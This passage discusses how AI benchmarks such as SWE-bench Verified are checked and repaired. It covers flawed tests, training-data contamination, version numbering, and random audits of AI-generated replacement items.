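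SWE-bench Verified shows that a single round of checking can miss flawed items. Experts screened 1,699 problems in 2024, using more than 5,000 reviews, but later audits still found many overspecified tests among the 500 problems that OpenAI kept.

But repair would not have saved that benchmark. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or the exact description of some tasks, presumably from training data, and better tests can't fix that. Continued repair also makes old and new scores hard to compare, and it can introduce new faults, as it did in KLEAR. If a team looks for defects mainly in the failures of today's leading models, it will tend to correct the scoring errors that lower those models' scores and miss the ones that raise them.

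Researchers can keep repairing a benchmark and still compare models if they number each version, publish a list of changes, and rerun the older models on each new version. That makes continued repair the better policy for agent tasks, which take a lot of work to write and can break at any time. One careful check may be enough for a set of plain questions that doesn't depend on anything outside it, as long as someone reads the items that the best models still get wrong.

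A team can also replace a defective AI-written item instead of repairing it, since a new question may cost less than a cent. But the replacement comes from the same generator and can have the same faults, so each new batch needs its own random audit.
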